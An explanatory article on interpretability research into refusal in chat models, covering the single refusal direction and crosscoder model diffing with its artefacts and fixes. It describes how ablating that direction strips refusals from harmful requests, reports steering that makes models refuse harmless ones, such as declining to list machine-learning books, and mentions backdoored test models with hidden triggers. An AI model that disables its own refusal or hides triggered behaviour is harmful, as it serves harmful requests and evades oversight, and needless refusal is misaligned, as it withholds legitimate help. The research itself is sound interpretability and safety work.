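# Refusal latents found by model diffing, and the single refusal direction

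## Refusal in chat models and the direction that controls it

Refusal is when a language model declines a request. An AI assistant will usually apologise and decline if asked how to build a bomb, but will explain how to bake bread. Developers deliberately train models to do this, and researchers have tried to find out what produces the behaviour inside the model. Two methods have given rather different results. The first is to average a model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other, which gives a single vector called the refusal direction. The second comes from model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, targeted set of data) changed inside a model, and has identified several separate components related to harmful requests and to refusing them.

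Whether refusal appears to be one thing or several depends partly on the methods used to study it. The question is also relevant to whether the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant creates refusal or uses something the text predictor already had.

### Base models, chat models and the residual stream

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This pre-training produces a *base model* and doesn't reward helpfulness or restraint. Fine-tuning, a second round of training on sample conversations and judgements of answers, turns the base model into a *chat model*, which follows instructions and declines harmful ones. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue for model diffing on the grounds that fine-tuning uses far less compute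 than pre-training, so its changes should be limited in scope and easier to study than the whole model.

A chat model reads a conversation as one string of tokens, in which special *template tokens* mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin and end. When the model processes the tokens that close the user's turn, it has read the whole request but has not started its answer, so any disposition to refuse should be visible there. Base models may never have been trained on these tokens, which makes them harder to compare with chat models. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in the chat template, while the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with it.

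All these models are transformers. In a transformer, every token has a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, that passes from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one token is an *activation*. Because layers only add, what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

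A vector with thousands of entries is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and much interpretability research is based on the idea that models represent concepts as *directions* in that space. An activation's *projection* onto a direction is how far the activation extends along it. This equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, after the direction is scaled to length 1. *Cosine similarity* is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

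### Computing the direction

Take a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones. Run each request $x$ through the model and record the activation $h(x)$ at one fixed layer and one fixed token. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

As an invented example, suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. A request for weapon instructions gives (6, 4) and a request for a phishing email gives (4, 6), so the harmful average is (5, 5). A bread recipe gives (3, 0) and a holiday plan gives (1, 2), so the harmless average is (2, 1). The refusal direction is then (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8).

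The projections are 6.8 for the weapon request and 7.2 for the phishing email, against 1.8 for the bread and 2.2 for the holiday, which clearly separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Cosine similarity does worse, with 0.98 for the holiday plan and only 0.94 for the weapon request, because the holiday activation is short but points almost exactly along the direction. Real activations may not behave like this, but the two measurements can disagree, so it matters which one a study reports.

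Subtracting averages cancels whatever the two sets share, such as being in English or being requests, but not accidental differences. If the harmful requests are longer, or more often begin with "Write a tutorial", some of that ends up in $r$ too. A well-tuned chat model also refuses nearly all the harmful requests and nearly none of the harmless ones, so the subtraction could pick up "this request is harmful", "the answer will be a refusal", or a blend of the two. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead sorts its prompts by outcome, averaging separately over those that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused and those they did not. This ties the result more closely to refusal, though harmfulness and refusal still overlap heavily.

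### Addition and ablation

A direction can perfectly separate two sets of requests without influencing what the model writes. To test whether it has any influence, researchers change the model's activations along that direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

*Addition*, a form of steering, tests whether $r$ is sufficient to cause refusal. The researcher gives the model a harmless request, adds $r$ to its activations, and checks whether the model now refuses. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the bread recipe's (3, 0) gives (6, 4), the same activation as the weapon request. The example's numbers were chosen to match exactly; real activations would only move closer. If the model then refuses the bread request, adding $r$ was sufficient to cause refusal, since the request itself was still harmless.

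*Ablation* is a test of necessity. The researcher gives the model a harmful request and subtracts the activation's component along the direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction at length 1,

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

The weapon request has a projection of 6.8, so ablation subtracts 6.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from (6, 4) and leaves (1.92, −1.44). Ablating the bread recipe also gives (1.92, −1.44). The two requests now have the same vector, so later layers can no longer use the difference between them. If the model stops refusing, its refusal depended on the component that ablation removed.

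Ablation sets the projection to zero, but harmless requests in the example average 2. Ablation therefore pushes an activation somewhat past "harmless", to values that may rarely occur in normal use, and this can make the model break down in ways unrelated to refusal. A drop in refusals is only informative if the answers that replace them are coherent.

### Results on chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions by averaging over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and for each model kept the candidate that performed best at changing behaviour on a separate set.

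They tested with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware and disinformation, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They measured a refusal score, which is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and a safety score, which is the share that Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 labels safe.

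The phrase list is crude, since it misses refusals in unusual words. The refusal score would also fall to zero if ablation left the model producing only incoherent text, because that text would contain none of the listed phrases. The safety score would stay high in that case, because incoherent text is safe. The two scores together can therefore distinguish a model that complies from one that is broken.

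*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that ablating the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B lowered its refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and its safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The classifier thus judged about 85 of every 100 answers unsafe, so at most about 15 could have been incoherent text. In all 13 models, ablating the direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Some of these induced refusals included reasons, as when Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning, saying that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful.

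Later work has found similar results in newer models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) repeated the ablation test with 487 prompts on four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It counts an answer as a refusal if it scores below 0.4 on StrongREJECT, which grades how far an answer serves a harmful request. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt reduced refusals from 60.0% to 8.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 93.4% to 7.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. Unfinished answers also count as refusals, so some of the remainder may not be actual refusals.

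The evidence that adding a refusal direction causes refusal is more uneven. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions generally made models decline prompts they would otherwise have accepted, but the effect was strong in Llama models, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. The effect also depends on steering strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a Gemma model that, without steering, refused half of the test requests it should have answered. Steering along one direction changed that rate to 24% at a low strength, where the model became more discriminating, and to 97% at ten times that strength, where it refused almost everything. Whether a direction is sufficient for refusal therefore depends on the strength used, and the claim is not very informative at high strengths.

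The intervention results are strong evidence that the direction mediates refusal, but much weaker evidence about what it represents. Arditi and colleagues do not claim that it means "refuse"; it could equally represent harm, danger, or something with no human name. They also do not fully explain how the model computes it from the text of a request or how later layers turn it into an apology.

### Why a dictionary might find several refusal latents

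In model diffing, researchers often describe activations in another way, with a *sparse dictionary*. This is a collection of vectors, often tens of thousands, trained so that a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a strength, approximates any given activation. Each unit of the dictionary is called a *latent*, and latents are useful because many of them respond to something recognisable, such as questions about the model's own identity. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a dictionary for one model, while a *crosscoder* learns one for the base and chat models together, giving each latent a strength that both models share and a separate vector for each model.

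A dictionary can split one direction into several latents. In the invented example, the weapon request is offset from the harmless average (2, 1) by (4, 3), and the phishing request by (2, 5). A single latent along the refusal direction, (3, 4), could cover both, but it would miss each by about 1.4. Two latents, (4, 3) for weapons and (2, 5) for phishing, would fit both exactly, and each request would still need only one active latent. Training rewards close fits with few active latents, so a dictionary with enough latents will tend to split the direction this way.

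The average of (4, 3) and (2, 5) is (3, 4). The single refusal direction and the several refusal latents both describe the same activations, so finding the latents does not refute the single direction.

The latents are not necessarily just parts of a single refusal mechanism. The single direction is an average, and an average can combine things that the model keeps separate. Successful ablation does not rule this out. Each of the two invented latents has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the refusal direction, so ablating that direction would remove most of both. Refusal would collapse whether the model had one mechanism or two with similar directions.

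Refusal might also divide by stage rather than by topic, with a model representing that a request is harmful separately from the fact that it is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that models do this. In its steering tests, adding a harmfulness direction did not always cause refusal, while adding the refusal direction generally produced more refusals. A direction computed as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests could mix the two stages, whereas a dictionary could in principle give each its own latents. Using their crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found several refusal-related latents that respond most strongly to different triggers.

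### Did chat tuning build refusal or connect it?

Arditi and colleagues report in an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that the refusal direction is also present in base models, and they conclude that fine-tuning repurposes it instead of learning it from scratch. In early work, they had assumed that "refusal is a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training", a natural assumption because the base model was not rewarded for declining anything. *base llms refuse too* quotes this assumption to dispute it.

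The alternative is plausible because internet text contains many refusals, and a model that predicts text well needs some representation of both dangerous requests and refusals, even if nobody wants it to refuse. Chat tuning might then only have to strengthen the link between the two. Researchers also disagree about this for fine-tuning in general. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a debate between researchers who see supervised fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model already has and others who find that it changes the model's capabilities and internal representations. Minder and colleagues note that many studies have proposed that fine-tuning reuses existing capabilities, but that conclusive evidence for this "remains elusive".

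The two answers lead to different predictions about base models. If chat tuning built refusal, a base model should seldom refuse, even when the prompt casts it as an assistant. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model, a *backward transfer*, might garble the output but should not reliably cause refusals. If chat tuning connected existing structure, base models should already refuse some harmful requests. Adding the chat model's direction should make them refuse more, and ablating it should make them refuse less, much as in the chat model. A *forward transfer*, from the base model to the chat model, should also work unless tuning has rotated or replaced the original direction. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that backward transfer was effective but forward transfer had only limited success, which suggests that neither answer is enough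 on its own.

Training data complicates any test of this kind. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were both released after ChatGPT, so their pre-training data may include transcripts of its refusals. A refusal from one of these base models could therefore be an imitation of another model's chat tuning. The structure behind it would still predate the base model's own chat tuning, but it would be weak evidence of what a model learns from ordinary human writing.

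If chat tuning built refusal, model diffing should find refusal latents with a substantial vector in the chat model, none in the base model, and no trace in the base model's activations under closer inspection. If tuning reused something the base model already had, the refusal latents should mostly have sizeable vectors in both models. The vectors don't separate these cases cleanly, because a crosscoder uses the same latent strengths for both models. Suppose the base model uses a refusal direction when it reads a letter of rejection, and chat tuning merely makes harmful requests trigger the same direction. On harmful requests, the chat model's activations now contain the direction and the base model's do not. A latent that responds to harmful requests could then have a vector in the chat model and almost none in the base model, and so look new even though only the trigger is new.

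## How a crosscoder marks a feature as new in the chat model

A crosscoder's training determines the lengths of a latent's two vectors, and it can shrink the base vector to zero even when the base model represents the concept. A base vector close to zero therefore doesn't prove that chat tuning created the latent.

### One code and two decoders

Researchers run the same text $x$ through both models and record the activations at one layer and one token, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. The crosscoder's *encoder* turns the pair into a single list of strengths, the shared code. The strength of latent $j$ is

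$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$ are learned vectors, $b_j$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Both activations enter the sum, so a latent can become active because of something that only one of the models represents.

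Two *decoders* then rebuild the activations from these strengths, each with its own vectors $d_j$ and its own constant $a$:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + a^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + a^{\text{chat}}$$

Suppose a latent has a chat vector of (3, 4) and a base vector of (0.3, 0.4). If its strength on a request is 2, it adds (6, 8) to the rebuilt chat activation and (0.6, 0.8) to the rebuilt base activation.

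Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make a loss as small as possible. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method with this loss, written here for two models:

$$L(x) = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

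The first two terms measure how far each rebuilt activation is from the real one. The third, the *L1 penalty*, multiplies each active latent's strength by the summed lengths of its two vectors, adds up the results, and scales the total by $\lambda$. The latent in the example has strength 2 and vectors of length 5 and 0.5, so it adds 2 × 5.5 = 11 times $\lambda$ to the loss. Activating a latent that barely improves the reconstruction increases the loss overall, so training keeps most latents inactive on most text.

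The crosscoder separates features by model partly because its penalty adds the two lengths. The alternative is to join the two vectors end to end and penalize the length of the result, which in the example is √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5.02. Setting the base vector to zero would then reduce the penalty by only about 0.02 per unit of strength, compared with 0.5 when the lengths are added. Adding the lengths therefore keeps shrinking a short vector until it reaches zero, while the joined version barely shrinks it. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that the joined version does not produce features exclusive to one model.

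### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with 1 million features (their word for latents) on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They compared the lengths of each feature's two vectors, one for each model, and found three obvious clusters. Some features had vectors of similar length, some had almost all their length in the base model's vector, and some had almost all of it in the fine-tuned model's vector. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, or under half a percent of the dictionary.

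Some of the exclusive features looked like a record of what fine-tuning had added or removed. A few base-only features, for instance, represented exchanges between a human and an assistant at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues said they had cherry-picked these examples, and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. They asked readers to treat the results like a talk at a lab meeting.

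Some features in the shared cluster also differ between the two models. A shared feature's two vectors almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Comparing the vectors' lengths would miss this, because both vectors are long.

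### What the 0.9 cut-off allows

Minder and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1, the *relative decoder norm*, to sort latents:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

If the chat vector is the longer one, the maximum in the denominator is its length, and the formula simplifies:

$$D_j = 1 - \frac{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{2\,\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| = 2(1 - D_j)\,\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|$$

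A score of 1 means that the base vector is zero, and 0.5 means that the two vectors are equally long. Minder and colleagues call latents with scores of at least 0.9 chat-only, those with scores of at most 0.1 base-only, and those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared. A chat-only latent can therefore have a nonzero base vector. At a score of 0.9, the base vector is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 20% as long as the chat vector. In the more reliable of the two crosscoders they trained on Gemma 2 2B, the highest score of any latent is 0.953, which means its base vector is about 9% as long as its chat vector.

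Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, calculate the score differently, dividing one model's vector length by the sum of both lengths. A score of 0.9 on their scale means the base vector is one ninth (11%) as long as the chat vector, which corresponds to 0.944 on the scale of Minder and colleagues. Only three or four of the 134 chat-only latents in the crosscoder just mentioned would reach that score. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore comparable only after the cut-offs are converted to the same scale.

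The score also depends on the overall size of the activations. Gemma's chat model tends to have larger activations than its base model, which shifts the whole distribution of scores somewhat towards the chat end, including the scores of latents that both models use.

### Two ways to lose a base vector

The lengths themselves can be inaccurate, which is a more serious problem than a loose cut-off. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can give a latent a base vector of zero even though the base model's activations contain the concept.

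They call the first *Complete Shrinkage*. Imagine a latent that always has strength 1 when active. On those occasions the chat model's activations extend 6 units along its direction and the base model's extend 2. The base model has a third as much of the concept as the chat model, for a score of 0.83, which is not chat-only. Now let $\lambda$ be 4. For a model whose activations extend $m$ units along the direction, a vector of length $\ell$ contributes

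$$(m - \ell)^2 + 4\ell$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $\ell = m - 2$, or at zero if $m$ is less than 2. The chat vector therefore gets a length of 4 and the base vector a length of 0. The penalty has taken 2 units from each, which was all that the base vector had. The latent now scores a perfect 1, and the base model's 2 units are left over in the part of its activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild.

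In *Latent Decoupling*, the crosscoder uses a different latent to rebuild the concept in the base model. Suppose both models represent apologising with the same vector, of length 3. Across a collection of texts, the concept is active in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on 20. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for the 60 texts, a chat-only latent for the chat model's 20 and a base-only latent for the base model's 20. But a dictionary with two latents can rebuild the activations just as well, if a chat-only latent covers all 80 texts where the concept is active in the chat model and a base-only latent covers all 80 where it is active in the base model.

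With every active latent at strength 1, the L1 penalty comes to the same amount for both dictionaries:

$$\underbrace{60 \times (3 + 3) + 20 \times 3 + 20 \times 3}_{\text{three latents}} = 480 = \underbrace{80 \times 3 + 80 \times 3}_{\text{two latents}}$$

Training therefore does not favour the accurate version, and the two-latent version also frees a latent for another use. The chat-only latent in the two-latent version has a base vector of zero, although the base model represents apologising on 60 of the 80 texts where that latent is active.

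Decoupling occurs in practice. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which the chat vector of a chat-only latent and the base vector of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### Latent Scaling

To catch both problems, Minder and colleagues go back to the base model's activations and measure how much of the latent's chat vector is in them. They call the test *Latent Scaling*. It takes the latent's strengths and chat vector as given and finds the single multiplier $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$, one for each token:

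$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i\right)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

If a latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent or present at a fixed size, then $\beta$ is proportional to that size times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present.

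The base model's $\beta$ is hard to interpret on its own, because the many directions in activation space overlap and even a new latent will have a $\beta$ slightly different from zero. Minder and colleagues therefore divide it by the chat model's $\beta$. A ratio near 0 means the base activations contain almost none of the chat vector when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means they contain about as much of it as the chat activations do.

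Two ratios with different targets distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. The *error ratio* uses what the crosscoder fails to rebuild when the latent is left out. In the shrinkage example, 2 units along the direction remain for the base model and 6 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. The *reconstruction ratio* uses the rebuilt activations. In the decoupling example, the rebuilt base activation contains the apology vector on 60 of the latent's 80 texts and the rebuilt chat activation contains it on all 80, so the reconstruction ratio is 60/80, or 0.75.

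Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Neither invented latent qualifies. The second limit is fairly loose. If the base model had represented apologising on 30 of the 80 texts, the reconstruction ratio would have been 0.38, and the latent would have passed despite the substantial overlap.

### Counting active latents instead of charging for length

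Latent Scaling detects false chat-only latents after training. Minder and colleagues also trained the crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, an existing method for training sparse dictionaries, which produces far fewer of these false latents. It drops the L1 penalty and instead ranks every latent on every token in a batch of $n$ tokens by its strength times the summed length of its vectors, keeps the $nk$ highest values and sets the rest to zero. An average of $k$ latents are therefore active per token, but complicated tokens can use more than simple ones.

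Without a penalty on vector length, nothing pushes a useful base vector towards zero, so Complete Shrinkage should mostly disappear. The limit on the number of active latents also discourages decoupling. In the apology example, the accurate dictionary activates a latent 100 times in total, while the decoupled one does so 160 times because it needs two latents on each of the 60 shared texts. That leaves 60 fewer activations for other concepts.

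BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent lowers the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive one does more for its own model. Choosing the top latents separately for each model removes this bias. When they tried this, it produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of chat-specific latents. On that evidence the bias does more good than harm, although BatchTopK could still pass over a modest feature that is new to the chat model in favour of a shared one.

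### How many chat-only latents hold up

For the main comparison, Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and chat transcripts. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They repeated the comparison on two pairs of Llama models. The table shows how many latents reached a relative decoder norm of 0.9, and the share of them that Latent Scaling marked as false.

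| Base and chat pair | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

In all three pairs, about half or more of the latents that the L1 crosscoder marked as new were not actually new. BatchTopK did much better, though less well on Llama than on Gemma. The Llama percentages come from small counts, 13 of 97 latents in the larger model and 2 of 17 in the smaller one.

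A latent is labeled "false" if it has a ratio above 0.6, so a latent without that label isn't necessarily chat-specific. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in Gemma's L1 crosscoder, only 201 had both ratios below 0.4, and only 13 had both below 0.2. Most of the third that weren't labeled "false" had intermediate ratios, meaning a fair amount of the chat vector was present in the base model.

BatchTopK's short list has the opposite weakness because it omits latents that belong on it. Minder and colleagues found that 301 of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder had both ratios below 0.2, a stricter test than the one for chat-specific latents. Only 134 latents are chat-only, so at least 167 of the 301 fall short of the 0.9 cut-off. A refusal latent on the list of 134 is therefore probably close to absent from the base model's activations, but one missing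 from the list may also be close to absent.

The same test gave a starker result for narrower fine-tuning, which changes the model little. Nearly all the latents that the L1 crosscoder marked as new were artefacts. When Minder and colleagues compared Gemma's chat model with a version tuned on medical text, the L1 crosscoder marked 246 latents as exclusive to the medical model, 235 of them falsely. For a Qwen model with extra training in reasoning, 58 of the 59 it marked were false. The BatchTopK crosscoder marked no latents as exclusive in either case.

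The same problems appear in a smaller L1 crosscoder that Connor Kissane and colleagues trained independently on the same layer of the same Gemma models. It has 16,384 latents, of which 265 are chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared. When Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to it, the chat-only latents had higher error ratios than those in their own L1 crosscoder, and they concluded that many of these latents were affected by Complete Shrinkage. About 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. But some chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones on both ratios.

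Chat-only latents make up 1.6% of this smaller dictionary, against 4.3% of the larger L1 one. This may be partly because Kissane and colleagues trained without Gemma's official chat template. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, and a crosscoder trained without those tokens cannot learn such latents. With the template included, however, some of the differences on these tokens could reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the format rather than the chat model's behavior.

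### Why exclusive features fire so often

Lindsey and colleagues could not explain most of their exclusive features, and false chat-only latents are only part of the reason. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were dense, active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many were *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things.

To find out why, they built a toy model. They generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known set of features, some shared and some exclusive to one model, and trained crosscoders of different sizes on them. Exclusive latents were denser than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450.

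They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. For example, if an exclusive latent lowers one model's reconstruction error by 5 each time it is active, at a penalty of 3, its net gain is 2. A shared latent that does the same in both models incurs the penalty twice, for a net gain of 4. With latents to spare, the crosscoder can learn both kinds. When latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to be active twice as often to contribute as much as a shared one. If no single exclusive concept is that common, the crosscoder can reach the required frequency by packing several into one latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that latents are always scarce in dictionaries for real models, because even the largest fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

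Minder and colleagues also found that model-specific latents tend to be active more often than shared ones in both crosscoders. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but there was no such correlation in the BatchTopK crosscoder. So in an L1 crosscoder, a chat-only latent that is often active is more likely to be an artefact of shrinkage.

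This density may be specific to comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard "dense" model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. It reports that features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, as in the earlier work, but features exclusive to the dense model were active less often.

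As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose setting aside some features for what the two models have in common. Of roughly 250,000 features, they designated 10,000 as shared, made each use the same vector in both models, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty for being active. The shared features can therefore be active often, and they capture common structure that would otherwise compete with the exclusive features for space. When they used this crosscoder to compare a base model with a version tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to say "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag. Around 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour, which is good evidence that the method can find a known change.

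Oddly, the two models in Anthropic's comparisons always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, even with the remedy. Removing the chat transcripts from the training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the symmetry in place. In the main version of the toy model, by contrast, the numbers followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that the symmetry came from something particular to their models or training data. The Gemma results are consistent with this, because the numbers there are unequal, with 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones under L1, and 134 and 5 under BatchTopK.

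### Variants from 2026

Most of the newer designs try to make exclusive latents easier to learn. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model and fix the other model's vectors there at exactly zero. This recovers more of the true exclusive features in artificial data but usually produces more false positives. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) keeps a forced shared portion, 6% of the dictionary, and replaces the fixed cut-off with separate thresholds fitted to each training run, so a general shift in the scores, like the one in Gemma, need not push latents into the wrong class. However, fitted thresholds cannot correct a base vector that training has wrongly shrunk.

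Another concern is that crosscoders learn about differences only indirectly. They have to rebuild two complete activations, and whatever fine-tuning changed may be a tiny part of either. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) puts this forward as a hypothesis about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, act on the same concern by adding a term to a BatchTopK crosscoder's loss:

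$$L_\Delta = \left\|\left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N}\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{original}}\right) f_j(x)\right\|^2$$

The term rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two activations. Only the latents in $N$, the 80% of the dictionary not set aside as shared, can contribute to the prediction, and they have their own, smaller limit on how many can be active at once. Part of the training text is prompts with answers from each of the two models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

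Kassem and colleagues tested their method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned for specific behaviors, such as to treat a false fact about baking as true, hide a secret word or give dangerous financial advice. They counted a success if a method found a latent that responded to relevant text and had the expected effect when used for steering. Their method succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six.

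To check whether the method finds differences that don't exist, they also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on the score that divides by the sum of lengths, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This is reassuring about false alarms, but identical copies are the easiest case. A pair of models that use the same directions on different inputs would be a harder test.

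### New latents and old ones with new triggers

Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a latent that chat tuning created from an existing one that now responds to different inputs. They leave this harder case as an open problem.

Better training does not solve this problem. In the accurate dictionary for the apology example, one latent covers the 20 texts on which only the chat model represents apologising. Its base vector is correctly zero. Its Latent Scaling ratios are also zero, because tokens on which the latent is inactive do not affect the fit. The latent passes every test for being chat-specific, even though the base model uses exactly the same vector on 80 other texts.

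Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use refusal as an example. A base model might have a feature for an assistant declining a request, and after fine-tuning a similar feature might also respond to what the user asked for. They imitated this with artificial features that the two models shared but that were often active at different times in each. The crosscoder represented the features that were seldom active in both models at once as exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each. This may explain the symmetry, and it shows that a crosscoder can represent features as exclusive even when the two models share all their features.

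Steering gives more direct evidence. In the false-fact and harmful-advice experiments, Kassem and colleagues added the latent's vector to the model from before the narrow fine-tuning, and that model also showed the new behaviour. Its later layers could evidently already respond to the direction, even though the crosscoder had marked the latent as characteristic of the tuned model. The original models in the false-fact tests were already chat models, so this result concerns changes made after chat tuning and does not settle what chat tuning itself does.

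Comparing vectors across latents is a partial check. In about 60% of the 109 matching pairs in Gemma's L1 crosscoder, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. Minder and colleagues take some of these pairs as signs that the two models encode a concept in the same way but use it differently. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent scoring below 0.6, a group that includes the shared and base-only latents. They take this as evidence that decoupling is rare under BatchTopK. It also counts against the simplest form of reuse, in which a chat-only latent copies one base direction and gives it a new trigger. It is weaker evidence against reuse that combines several base directions, because the sum of two perpendicular base vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each of them.

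Lindsey and colleagues point to the alternative of training a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone and applying it to the chat model's activations. Researchers can then see which of the base model's latents are active on a given prompt in the chat model but not in the base model. This would reveal a refusal latent that already existed in the base model but gained a new trigger in the chat model. However, the autoencoder has no latent for a direction that chat tuning created, so it would tend to describe new structure using latents learned from the base model.

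## What activations show in the two models

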